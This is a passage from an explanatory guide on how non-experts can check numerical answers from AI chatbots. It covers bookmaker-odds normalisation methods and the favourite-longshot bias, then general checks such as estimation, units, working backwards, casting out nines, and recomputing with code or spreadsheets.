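Agreement between chatbots may be weak evidence for the same reason. Models learn from text that includes such guides, so two of them could repeat the mistake without either copying the other. This is an inference, as Whelan did not test any chatbots. It suggests that working through a numerical example is a better check on this formula than counting the sources that give it. Whelan's *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin* offers two free spreadsheets that use the correct version.

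Large margins are common on accumulators, in which the winnings from each bet go on the next and every bet must win. If each of five bets pays back 90p per £1 on average, the accumulator pays back £0.9⁵, or about 59p, so the expected loss is 41%. A model that added the five 10% margins would wrongly give 50%. Whelan notes that bookmakers in Colorado kept 17.5% of the money staked on accumulators and similar combined bets, compared with 6.7% on other bets.

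### Why proportional normalisation may be the wrong method

The assumption that every outcome carries the same margin is often wrong. Bets on longshots, which are outcomes with a small chance of winning, tend to lose a larger share of the money staked than bets on favourites. Researchers call this the favourite-longshot bias.

The pattern is very strong in American horse racing. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, analysed 6.4 million horse starts between 1992 and 2001. Backing the favourite in every race would have lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random would have lost 23%, and backing horses at 100/1 or longer would have lost about 61%.

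If bookmakers build a larger margin into outsiders' odds, proportional normalisation removes too little from the reciprocals of those odds and too much from the reciprocal of the favourite's. It therefore tends to overstate an outsider's chance and understate the favourite's.

Economists have offered several explanations for the bias. Bettors may enjoy the risk of a long shot, or they may overestimate small chances. Both theories can account for the odds on individual horses, so Snowberg and Wolfers tested them on more complicated bets, such as picking the first two horses in order. The theory that people misjudge probabilities predicted the odds on those bets better.

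Competition between bookmakers may also affect the bias. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, argue that people who bet on longshots respond less to changes in the odds, so a bookmaker with a monopoly can charge them more. They argue that the bias would not appear in a fully competitive market. If they are right, the appropriate correction depends on which market the odds came from.

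Evidence from prediction markets is another reason not to apply one correction everywhere. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 8 cents corresponds to roughly an 8% chance. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million trades there in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, although the margin of error included no loss. Purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar.

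In sports, however, the cheap contracts made money. They also gained 4.1 cents per dollar across all categories when the researchers grouped related contracts by event and weighted each event equally. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) found that favourites became much more overpriced in the last 12 hours before the day's peak temperature. Raising the favourite's probability during those hours, as the usual correction does, would have made the estimate worse. The study covered only ten cities and a one-month test period, but it shows that the bias can reverse.

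### The rival methods

Several methods allow the margin to differ between outcomes. In the formulas below, r is the reciprocal of an outcome's decimal odds, B is the overround and n is the number of outcomes.

- **Additive:** p = r − (B − 1) ÷ n. This method assumes that the bookmaker added the same number of percentage points to every outcome. It subtracts 1.59 points from each reciprocal in the football match. It can give a very unlikely outcome a negative probability.
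- **Power:** p = rᵏ, with k chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. Raising a number below 1 to a power above 1 shrinks small numbers by a larger proportion than big ones, so the outsider loses proportionally more. For the football odds, k is about 1.055. The method assumes that one exponent describes the bookmaker's pricing of every outcome.
- **Shin:** p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)r² ÷ B) − z] ÷ [2(1 − z)], with z chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. The economist Hyun-Song Shin's model assumes that some bettors are insiders who already know the winner. The bookmaker shortens the odds on outsiders to limit the cost of paying insiders at long odds. In the model, z is the share of money that insiders bet, here about 0.024.

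All three give the favourite a higher chance than proportional normalisation does. The last column of the table shows the average payback on a £1 bet if the method's probabilities are correct.

| Method | Favourite | Middle outcome | Outsider | Payback per £1, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 63.6% | 22.7% | 13.6% | 0.955, 0.955, 0.955 |
| Additive | 65.1% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 0.976, 0.933, 0.889 |
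| Power | 65.2% | 22.0% | 12.8% | 0.978, 0.924, 0.898 |
| Shin | 64.7% | 22.3% | 12.9% | 0.971, 0.938, 0.906 |

A correct answer from a rival method therefore fails the product check. The check is still useful, but a user who sees unequal products should ask which method the model used before deciding that the answer is wrong. With a rival method, the products for this match fall steadily from the favourite to the outsider. The false answer's products (0.939, 0.995 and 0.959) do not follow that order, and its 62.6% for the favourite is lower than every method's figure in the table.

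The additive and power methods also have exact checks. For the additive method, subtracting each probability from the reciprocal of its odds must always give the same number, here 0.0159. For the power method, dividing the logarithm of each probability by the logarithm of the reciprocal of its odds must always give k. Shin's method is much harder to check by hand, so it is more practical to use a short program.

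A user should not assume that Shin's z measures the share of bets placed by insiders. A chatbot that reports z = 0.024 might add that insiders placed 2.4% of the bets, but Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, argues that z doesn't justify this conclusion. The usual way of calculating z assumes that the bookmaker makes no gross profit. But Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, reported keeping 11.8% of the money staked with its British and Irish sportsbook in 2023.

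When a real bookmaker's odds include a profit, the calculation wrongly counts that profit as protection against insiders. For an evenly matched two-player contest with an overround of 1.05, it gives z = 0.05 even if there are no insiders. Whelan concludes that a high z shows only that the margin is high. Shin's probabilities may still be good estimates, since a formula can fit the bias without explaining it correctly.

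### How much the choice matters

Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, compared the methods on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons, with odds from five bookmakers. They scored each method by its average log-loss over all matches, where lower is better. The log-loss for a match is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the actual result. A method that gave the result 63.6% scores 0.45, and one that gave it 13.6% scores 2.00.

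The table compares the average scores for the proportional and power methods. Its last column comes from a separate model in which Goto and colleagues raised the reciprocals of the odds to a fitted power and then normalised them. An exponent of 1 would mean no favourite-longshot bias, and a higher exponent means a stronger bias.

| Bookmaker | Proportional | Power | Difference | Fitted exponent |
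|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00431 | 0.00018 | 1.06 |
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00334 | 0.00038 | 1.08 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00350 | 0.00067 | 1.12 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00349 | 0.00076 | 1.12 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00455 | 0.00120 | 1.15 |

The power method scored better for every bookmaker, and its advantage was larger where the bias was stronger. But the differences are tiny. For Bet365, the typical probability given to the actual result (the geometric mean) rises from 36.65% to 36.67%. Giving each result a one-third chance would produce a log loss of 1.0986. Using the odds instead of equal chances improves the log loss about 250 times as much as switching from the proportional method to the power method.

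Proportional normalisation is good enough for a casual user who wants to know roughly how likely a team is to win. The football favourite's chance is 63.6% by one method and 65.2% by another, and few everyday decisions depend on the difference. The false answer's error is also small. If the proportional probabilities were correct, using the false answer instead would add about 0.0003 to the expected log-loss. But it is still a mistake, and the same faulty calculation could do more harm with other odds.

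However, Goto and colleagues found that all the methods that correct for the bias, including the power method, tended to predict too few draws, while proportional normalisation got the number about right for all five bookmakers. A draw usually has fairly long odds, so these methods treat it like any other longshot, but the bias seems to be weaker for draws. If the 4.20 in the football match is the draw, proportional normalisation's 22.7% could be a better estimate than the power method's 22.0%, even if the power method is better for the favourite.

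Goto and colleagues also proposed their own method, p = r − c√(1 − r), with c chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. It gives 65.5%, 22.1% and 12.4% for the football match. It had the lowest log-loss for three of the five bookmakers, while the power method was best for Bet365 and William Hill. They justify it on the grounds that bookmakers aim for the same profit whatever the result, but Whelan cites several studies in which bookmakers instead accepted unbalanced bets to increase their expected profit. The method's good scores do not depend on this justification and are a better reason to use it.

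The choice of method matters more for longshots and large margins. In an invented eight-horse race with decimal odds of 2, 4, 6, 9, 15, 21, 34 and 51, the overround is 1.19, so the formula gives a margin of 16%. Proportional normalisation gives the horse at 51 a 1.65% chance, while the power method gives it 1.21%. The gap is less than half a percentage point, but the first figure is more than a third higher than the second. The favourite's chance is 42.0% under proportional normalisation and 45.9% under the power method. The additive method gives the horse at 51 a chance of −0.4%, which anyone can reject because a probability can't be negative.

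Strumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that proportional normalisation produced biased probabilities. The methods differed enough to lead to contradictory conclusions when researchers used the probabilities to measure match uncertainty. A student who asks a chatbot to convert a whole season of odds should therefore record the method and try a second one.

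### Why bettors lose more than the formula predicts

The favourite-longshot bias also affects the bookmaker's margin. Even the correct formula, 1 − 1 ÷ overround, assumes that every outcome carries the same margin. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, compared the formula's predictions with what a bettor would have lost by placing equal stakes on every outcome in 84,230 European football matches and 58,112 professional tennis matches.

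| Sport | Average loss predicted by the formula | Actual average loss | Loss on the least likely tenth of bets | Loss on the most likely tenth of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 6.5% | 7.8% | 17% | 2% |
| Tennis | 5.4% | 7.4% | 23% | 3% |

Actual losses were higher than predicted in every football season and every year of tennis studied. This is because the formula in effect weights each outcome by its probability, so the favourite's low margin counts most, whereas with equal stakes the outsider's high margin counts just as much.

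Suppose the power method turns the football odds into the true probabilities. On average, a £1 bet then pays back 97.8p on the favourite, 92.4p on the middle outcome and 89.8p on the outsider. A bettor who puts £1 on each gets back an average of £2.80 of the £3, a loss of 6.7%, whereas the formula gives 4.5%.

The extra loss depends on the bets. A bettor who backs only strong favourites may lose less than the formula predicts, and one who backs longshots may lose far more. A chatbot that answers "you will lose 4.5% on average" has done the arithmetic correctly but doesn't state an assumption that makes the answer too optimistic for many bettors.

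### Which decisions need knowledge of betting

Most of the decisions in this task need no knowledge of betting, though several need a look at the original page.

| Decision | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Whether the model divided and added correctly | A calculator, the sum check and the product check |
| Whether the margin formula is right | A small example with imaginary stakes |
| Whether the odds are decimal, fractional or American | The original page and a definition of each format |
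| Whether the list of outcomes is complete, and how many can win | The rules of the bet |
| Whether to correct for the favourite-longshot bias, and by which method | Past results from similar bets, or advice from someone who knows them |
| Whether the bookmaker's estimates are any good | Knowledge of the sport and the market |

A non-expert can make all these decisions easier by asking the chatbot to list the odds in decimal form, give the overround and name the method. The user can then compare the inputs with the original page and apply the right check. If the choice of method would change what the user does, as it might for a bet on a 50/1 horse, the user can ask for both the proportional and power results and treat the gap between them as uncertainty about the answer.

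## Checks that need no knowledge of the subject

Most chatbot answers lack the built-in exact checks that betting odds have, but a user with a pocket calculator can still test a number in several general ways. The checks below run roughly from least to most effort.

### Rough size

A user can check an answer by rounding every number in the question to one significant digit, doing the calculation mentally and comparing the result with the answer. For 62 × 79, this gives 60 × 80 = 4,800, so 48,980 can't be right, but 4,898 could be.

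It is best to make the estimate before reading the answer. *Unreliable numbers* (Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns, 2015) points out that people who use a calculator with no precise expectation of the result are unlikely to notice a wrong one. The same is probably true of chatbot users.

This rounding check catches errors by a factor of ten well. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, call this an "out by 10 error", which a single misplaced decimal point or extra zero can cause. Such errors can have serious consequences. *Where do nursing students make mistakes when calculating drug doses?* cites a study of a children's hospital in which 8% of medication incidents involved a tenfold error in the dose. The check misses any error smaller than the effect of the rounding, so the wrong answer 4,858 for 62 × 79 passes.

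### Units

The user can write the unit beside each number and cancel units as in a fraction. If the remaining unit is not the one the question asks for, something is wrong.

Relias Media's *Pediatric Corner*, a column in a trade newsletter, contains an error that checking the units reveals. In its example, a doctor orders 2.8 mg of morphine for a boy who weighs 28 kg, and the drug comes as a liquid with 10 mg in each millilitre. A second nurse catches a mistake with the concentration, but the column then gives the correct dose as ".28 mg". Dividing milligrams by milligrams per millilitre leaves millilitres, so the dose should be 0.28 mL. Anyone who took the printed unit literally would give the boy a tenth of the ordered dose.

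Checking units catches a division done upside down, a multiplication that should have been a division, and many forgotten conversions. It can't catch a wrong number with the right unit, or a number with a false label. It is also of little use for percentages and odds, which have no units to cancel.

### Totals and bounds

Parts should add up to the whole, apart from rounding. Many answers also have limits that follow from the question. An average must lie between the smallest and largest values, and a sale price must be below the full price.

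Giannouli (2013), in *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, asked 300 university students to add 1,000 + 40 + 1,000 + 30 + 1,000 + 20 + 1,000 + 10 in their heads, seeing one number at a time. Only 23% gave the correct total of 4,100, while 61% said 5,000. Working out an upper limit would have ruled out 5,000. The four thousands make 4,000 and each of the other four numbers is at most 40, so the total can't exceed 4,160.

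A total works as a check because it gives the user a second way to get the same number. *The Effect Of Interface Type On Visual Error Checking Behavior* (Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues) describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to double-check the numbers they had typed caught only 36% of their errors. When the task also included a third number determined by the other two, comparing the numbers exposed every error.

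However, wrong parts can add up to the right total. The false probabilities for the football match added up correctly, and each was between 0% and 100%.

### Working backwards

A user can check an answer by reversing the calculation. If 79 × 62 were 4,858, dividing 4,858 by 79 would give 62. It gives 61.49, so the answer has a wrong digit that the size check missed. Rounding in the model's answer can also cause a small mismatch.

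Percentage changes are easy to test by applying them to the original number. Suppose a rent rises from £800 to £920 and a chatbot calls this a 13% increase. Adding 13% to £800 gives £904, so the answer is wrong. The chatbot divided the £120 rise by the new rent instead of the old one, and the correct figure is 15%.

Putting an answer back into the question also works on puzzles. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, repeats a well-known one from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: a bat costs a dollar more than a ball, and together they cost $1.10. About half of people immediately say the ball costs ten cents, when it actually costs five. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

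Working backwards from an answer can reveal a wrong method if the user undoes the steps in the problem rather than the chatbot's formula. In the earlier example of a £100 coat with 20% off and then a further 10% off, the chatbot added the discounts and gave £70. Undoing its formula gives £70 ÷ 0.7 = £100, which matches the original price but tests only the arithmetic. Undoing the two discounts one at a time also tests the method, and gives £70 ÷ 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = £97.22, which doesn't match.

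Working backwards from the answer catches nearly all slips in short calculations. It is tedious when there are many steps, and it can't reveal a wrong input, because the user returns to the same wrong number.

### Extreme cases

A user can test a formula by replacing its numbers with ones for which the answer is obvious, such as 0, 1 or 100%. For example, a formula that adds successive discounts together would make a £100 coat free after two 50% discounts. The coat should cost £25, because the second discount halves the remaining £50, so the formula is wrong.

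This check is meant to catch method errors. The user has to know which formula the model used and apply it to the easy numbers. Asking the model to solve the easy case isn't the same test, because the model may use a different formula the second time.

Testing a formula on an extreme case can't reveal an arithmetic mistake in the original calculation. Some wrong formulas also give the right answer in the obvious cases. For example, a loan formula that charges interest on the full amount borrowed for the whole term is correct when the interest rate is zero or the borrower repays everything in a single payment at the end, but it is wrong for nearly every other loan.

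### Casting out nines

Casting out nines is an old check that compares remainders on division by 9. The user can find a number's remainder without dividing by adding up its digits, and then the digits of the result, until one digit is left. A final 9 counts as 0. The user then does the original calculation with these single digits, reduces the result in the same way, and compares it with the digit obtained from the model's answer.

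For 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011:

- 555,555 has digits that sum to 30, and 3 + 0 = 3.
- 123,456 has digits that sum to 21, and 2 + 1 = 3.
- The answer should therefore leave 3 + 3 = 6.
- 679,011 has digits that sum to 24, and 2 + 4 = 6, so it passes.

Missing a carry is one of two common mistakes that language models make in long addition. If the model misses the carry into the thousands column, it writes 678,011, which is only 0.15% too low, too small an error for a size check to catch. The remainder check does catch it, because the digits sum to 23, which leaves a remainder of 5 instead of 6 when divided by 9.

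If the model shifts one number by a column, as in the earlier example from Bie and colleagues, it writes 5,679,006. The digits of that answer sum to 33, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 9, so the answer passes the remainder check. But a rough estimate, 600,000 + 100,000 = 700,000, shows that the answer is about eight times too large.

The reason is that 10 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 9. For any whole number n,

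10 × n = 9 × n + n

10 × n is 9 × n plus n, and 9 × n is a multiple of 9, so 10 × n and n leave the same remainder when divided by 9. Shifting a number one place to the left multiplies it by 10, so shifting it any number of places to the left leaves the remainder unchanged. Adding the digits works for the same reason, since 500,000 leaves the same remainder as 5.

A missed carry makes the answer too small by 1, 10, 100 or another power of ten. Each of these leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a single missed carry always lowers the answer's remainder by 1 (or turns a 0 into an 8). A missed carry and an unnecessary one in the same sum would leave the remainder unchanged.

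The check also misses swapped digits, because the order of the digits doesn't affect their sum. For example, the digits of the diner's £11.25 tip and those of the correct £11.52 both sum to 9. The students' wrong total of 5,000 also passes, because it exceeds the correct 4,100 by 900, a multiple of 9.

A random wrong answer would pass this check about one time in nine, so a match is not proof. The medieval mathematician al-Baghdadi treated it as proof when he checked square roots, according to *Extraction de la racine carree d'un entier naturel chez al-Baghdadi* (2019). In one example he takes 61 as the square root of 3,721, and both 61² and 3,721 leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 9. But 16, the same answer with its digits swapped, would also pass, because 16² is 256, which leaves the same remainder.

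A similar check with 11 catches most swaps of neighbouring digits and most one-place shifts. The user alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right, and compares the remainders after dividing by 11. This would catch the wrong tip. It misses the shift above because 555,555 happens to be a multiple of 11, so a size check is still worth making.

Casting out nines works for adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers. It also works for exact decimals if the user ignores the decimal point when multiplying, or converts amounts of money to pence. It doesn't work on rounded answers, which rules out most divisions. It is most useful for numbers too long for a calculator's display, which are also the numbers that models are most likely to get wrong.

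The table applies three of the checks to wrong answers from this section and earlier ones.

| Wrong answer | Correct answer | Mistake | Rough size | Working backwards | Casting out nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678,011 | 679,011 | Missed carry | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 5,679,006 | 679,011 | Shifted number | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 4,858 | 4,898 | Wrong tens digit | Missed | Caught | Caught |
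| £11.25 | £11.52 | Swapped digits | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| £70 | £72 | Added the discounts | Missed | Caught only by undoing each discount | Missed |
| £2,083 | £1,667 | Wrong tax-free allowance | Missed | Missed | Not usable (rounded) |

For a calculation with one or two steps, working backwards is usually the best single check.

### A loan payment

Suppose someone wants to borrow £10,000 for five years at 6% a year and asks a chatbot for the monthly payment. The chatbot replies £183.33. The standard formula is

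payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the monthly interest rate (0.005) and n is the number of payments (60). It gives £193.33, but many borrowers don't know the formula.

Users who are not experts can still set limits on the monthly payment. With no interest, it would be £10,000 ÷ 60 = £166.67. If the borrower owed the full £10,000 for all five years, the interest would be £3,000 and the payment £216.67. The chatbot's £183.33 lies between the two, so it passes this check.

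A better check is to estimate the interest alone. The debt falls from £10,000 to nothing, so on average the borrower owes about half of it, and the interest should be about half of £3,000, or £1,500. Sixty payments of £183.33 come to about £11,000, which leaves only £1,000 for interest. That is a third less than expected, so the borrower should recheck the payment. The correct payment leaves £1,600, slightly more than the estimate because the debt falls slowly at first.

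The chatbot's payment is only 5% too low, but its interest is more than a third too low. Subtracting the known part of an answer, here the £10,000, makes an error in the rest much easier to see. The check would also catch a payment of £216.67, which comes from calculating interest on the full £10,000 throughout.

### A dose by weight

Suppose a medicine's instructions give a dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. A parent tells a chatbot that their child weighs 45, meaning pounds, and the chatbot replies that the dose is 450 mg.

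A dose of 450 mg doesn't look odd to someone who doesn't know the drug, but dividing it by 10 mg/kg gives a weight of 45 kg. The child weighs 45 pounds, which is 20.4 kg, so the dose should be 204 mg. The chatbot's arithmetic was correct, but it used the weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms, which made the dose 2.2 times too large. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has received reports of hospital staff making the same mistake when recording weights, which led to patients getting nearly double the dose.

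The parent could make this check only because the instructions gave the dose per kilogram. Similarly, a nurse explains in another edition of Relias Media's *Pediatric Corner* that a colleague cannot check an order for "204 mg" without the child's weight, but can confirm both the weight and the calculation if the order says "10 mg/kg, total dose 204 mg". If a check on a medicine fails, the parent should ask a pharmacist or doctor before giving any dose.

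### Whether an error of 1% matters

A size check can only reveal an error larger than the error in the estimate. The estimate of 4,800 for 62 × 79 is 2% too low, so it can't distinguish 4,898 from 4,858. Rounding to one significant digit can change a number by as much as a third (15 becomes 20), and rounding to two digits can still change it by nearly 5%. To detect an error of 1% reliably, the user would have to keep at least three digits of every number, and at that point the exact calculation is easier.

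An arithmetic error often doesn't matter. The simplest way to find out whether it does is to make the decision again with the answer a few per cent higher and lower. If a borrower can afford £1,000 a month and the true mortgage payment is £843, a chatbot's answer of £852 won't change their choice. But if another lender charges £847, the error makes the cheaper loan look more expensive. An error of £9 a month also adds up to £2,700 over 25 years.

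Small errors matter most when the user wants the difference between two large numbers. If a household earns £3,000 a month and spends £2,900, it saves £100. A 1% error in the income changes the savings by £30, or 30%.

The accuracy of the inputs also limits the accuracy of the result. In an exercise reported in *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin*, Prasad, Shenton and colleagues (2013) counted a calculated dose of a seizure drug as wrong only if it was more than 10% out. They note that doctors often have to estimate the weight of a child who is having a seizure. A 1% arithmetic error adds little to the uncertainty in such an estimate. A tax return is different because the inputs and the amount due are exact.

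### Errors in the check itself

People make mistakes when they check. Panko compiled research on human error from many fields and puts the usual error rate at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets alone made errors in 3.9% of cells on average.

Errors accumulate across a spreadsheet's formulas as they do across the steps of a language model's working. If each formula has a 2% to 5% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with ten original formulas has an 18% to 40% chance of containing an error, according to *Thinking is Bad*. *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) reports that 51% of the spreadsheets in a set of experiments contained errors, though most had only 25 to 50 cells.

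Calculators and round numbers both help people avoid arithmetic errors. Prasad and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students to calculate doses of 18 mg/kg and 20 mg/kg for five imaginary children. The table shows how many of the 300 answers of each type were wrong by more than 10%.

| Dose | Without a calculator | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 18 mg/kg | 28 (9.3%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| 20 mg/kg | 1 (0.3%) | 3 (1.0%) |

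This supports using easy numbers for the rough estimate. For a child who weighs 23 kg, the user can estimate 18 × 23 as 20 × 23, which is 460. Subtracting a tenth gives the exact answer, 414. The few errors with a calculator may have come from typing. Thimbleby and colleagues estimate from laboratory work that people mistype about 3.5% of numbers without noticing. They also found that on many devices, deleting an accidental second decimal point removes the first one too.

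*Categorical and continuous* reports that people's error rates, like those of models, rise considerably when an addition needs a carry, so someone who repeats a model's long addition by hand may make a mistake in the same column.

Reading through someone else's working is even less reliable. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to find them, first alone and then in groups of three. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) used 97 errors that other students had made naturally. They also report a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson with more experienced spreadsheet users.

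| Study | Inspectors | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko | Students alone | 8 planted | 63% |
| Panko | The same students in groups of three | 8 planted | 83% |
| Aurigemma and Panko | Students alone | 97 natural | 56% |
| Anderson | 65 people with 6.8 years' experience on average | 15 planted | 37% |

The groups did better only because they pooled what their members had already found. No group discovered a new error, and one missed an error that a member had found alone. The inspectors who worked alone were also overconfident.

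The students in the 2010 study found 69% of execution errors, where someone entered the right plan wrongly, but only 48% of planning errors, which are close to method errors. Two automatic checking tools did far worse than the students, giving 5 useful flags out of 970 opportunities.

Inspecting a whole spreadsheet is harder than dividing one number by another, so these rates are a poor guide to the reliability of a single calculator check. They are more relevant to a user who reads through a chatbot's long calculation, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is right.

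A failed check is a reason to repeat the check, because the user may have made the mistake. Suppose a model gets 2% of sums wrong and a user makes a mistake in 3% of checks. In 1,000 sums, the user would find about 20 real errors and raise about 29 false alarms (3% of the 980 correct answers), so most failed checks would come from the user's own mistakes. If the user repeated each failed check and the mistakes were independent, only about one false alarm would remain, along with the 20 or so real errors.

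These rates are invented, and slips aren't fully independent. Someone who misreads a digit once may misread it again, so repeating the check with a different method is better. The leading models now make very few errors in everyday sums, so a single failed check is even more likely to be a false alarm.

### Bringing the inputs and the formula into view

Most of these checks test whether an answer is consistent with its own inputs and formula, so they can miss errors in the inputs or formula themselves. The saver with the wrong £25,000 allowance could do every arithmetic check in this section without discovering the mistake.

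Better arithmetic does not remove the risk of choosing the wrong method. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, describes a study in which students who used calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. Another study in the review found no significant difference, so calculators may not make people worse at choosing a method, but there is little sign that they help.

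A user can ask the model for the missing information:

- "List every number you used, with its unit. For each one, say whether it came from my message, from a source you can name, or from your own assumption."
- "State the formula in words. What has to be true for it to apply here?"
- "Is there another accepted method, and what answer would it give?"
- "Show the result of each step before rounding."

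The first question would probably have helped the saver, because an accurate list would give the £25,000 as a figure from the saver's own message, showing that nobody had looked it up. The list would also have shown the parent a weight of 45 kg. The second question gives the user a formula to try on an extreme case, and the third is useful for problems with competing methods, such as the betting odds.

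The replies need checking too. A model can name a source that doesn't contain the figure, or describe a formula it didn't use. The user should open the source, compare the other inputs with the original documents, and put the listed numbers through the stated formula on a calculator. If the result differs from the model's answer, either the list is incomplete or there is a mistake in the model's work or the user's. If the results match, the user still has to decide whether the formula suits the situation.

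## Computing the answer a second time

When a calculation is too long to check by hand, a user can get a second result and compare it with the first. The user can enter the formula in a spreadsheet or dedicated calculator, ask the model to run code, ask it the same question several times, or ask a different model. A second result is useful only if it is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake, and that depends on which parts of the work are new.

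### Running code

For the football odds, a user could write: "Run a program to do this, and print the odds you used next to the results." The program needs only a few lines of Python, a common programming language:

```
odds = [1.50, 4.20, 7.00]
reciprocals = [1 / d for d in odds]
overround = sum(reciprocals)
print(odds, overround, [r / overround for r in reciprocals])
```

The arithmetic is then exact apart from negligible rounding errors, but the model still chooses the formula, enters the inputs and does the copying. If it entered fractional odds of 4/1 as 4.0, as in the tennis example, the program would run normally and give the same wrong chances. The model can also make copying mistakes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did when it used code in Google's addition test. If the program prints the odds with the results, the user can compare the odds with the original page and the results with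 the reply.

If the product can run code, recomputing the answer with code usually adds only a short wait. The best sign that code ran is the program's output, which many products keep in a panel that the user has to open. A program in the reply doesn't prove this, because a model can write a program and guess its output without running it. If no output is visible, the user can paste the program into a free website that runs Python.

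### What code fixes in medicine and tax

Doctors use standard formulas to estimate things like kidney function, so researchers can check a model's clinical calculations. The main test is MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a result. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) argues that the benchmark mostly tests recall of formulas and decimal arithmetic, not clinical reasoning. This makes it well suited to studying arithmetic errors.

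In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,100 of these cases, covering 55 formulas.

| What the model had to do | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Do the arithmetic itself, with the formula and inputs supplied | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Write code, with the formula and inputs supplied | 75.3% | 90.5% |
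| Write code and find the formula and inputs itself | 28.0% | 44.7% |

Using code raised the larger model's score by seven percentage points, while the smaller model's gain could be due to chance. Both models scored about 46 points lower when they also had to find the formula and inputs, even though a computer still did the arithmetic. A model faces this task, shown in the last row, when a user pastes in a document and asks for a number.

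These models are small and fairly old, but a newer one had similar trouble with formulas. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program for each of the 55 formulas. When it wrote them without looking anything up, the programs were right in 74.5% of cases, even with the correct inputs. When it worked from published rules and revised each program against eight solved examples, the programs were right in 94.9% of cases.

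A smaller model then read the patients' notes and supplied the inputs, and the whole system got 86.7% of the cases right. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a misread input and 66 came from the programs, including their rules for rounding and dates. One program searched a drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone when converting the dose. Its arithmetic was correct, but it gave 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

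*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on American tax returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025). Earlier models had used the wrong tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility on that test. The table shows the share of returns correct under strict marking.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with web search | First version of a program | Program revised after running it |
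|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the comparison is approximate. The direct answers had about 83% of individual entries right, but one wrong entry makes the whole return wrong.

GPT-6's first program was excellent, but Claude Opus 5.5's did worse than that model's direct answers with web search. All three models did very well once they could revise their programs. Testing a program seems to matter as much as running one. Users can do a simple test of both the formula and the arithmetic by asking the model to run its program on a published example with a known answer, such as one from the tax authority's guidance, before running it on their own figures.

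### Using a spreadsheet or a dedicated calculator

With a spreadsheet, the user enters the inputs and the computer does the arithmetic, so the model does neither. For the football odds, the steps are:

1. Type the three odds into cells A1 to A3, reading them from the original page.
2. Enter `=1/A1` in B1 and copy it down to B3.
3. Enter `=SUM(B1:B3)` in B4 to get the overround.
4. Enter `=B1/B$4` in C1 and copy it down to C3. The dollar sign keeps the formula pointing at the total.

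This takes a few minutes and catches both slips and misread odds. It doesn't test the method if the formula came from the chatbot.

If people mistype 3.5% of numbers, as Thimbleby and colleagues estimated, someone who enters ten numbers to redo a calculation has about a 30% chance of mistyping at least one. But a typing mistake will usually make the two results disagree, so it is more likely to waste time than to hide an error.

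A dedicated calculator, such as one on a tax authority's website, also supplies the formula, so it can reveal a method error. Built-in spreadsheet functions do the same for common problems. For the earlier loan of £10,000 over five years at 6%, `=PMT(0.06/12,60,-10000)` gives the correct monthly payment of £193.33. A user who forgets to divide the annual rate by 12 gets £618.76, far above the upper limit of £216.67 from the earlier check.

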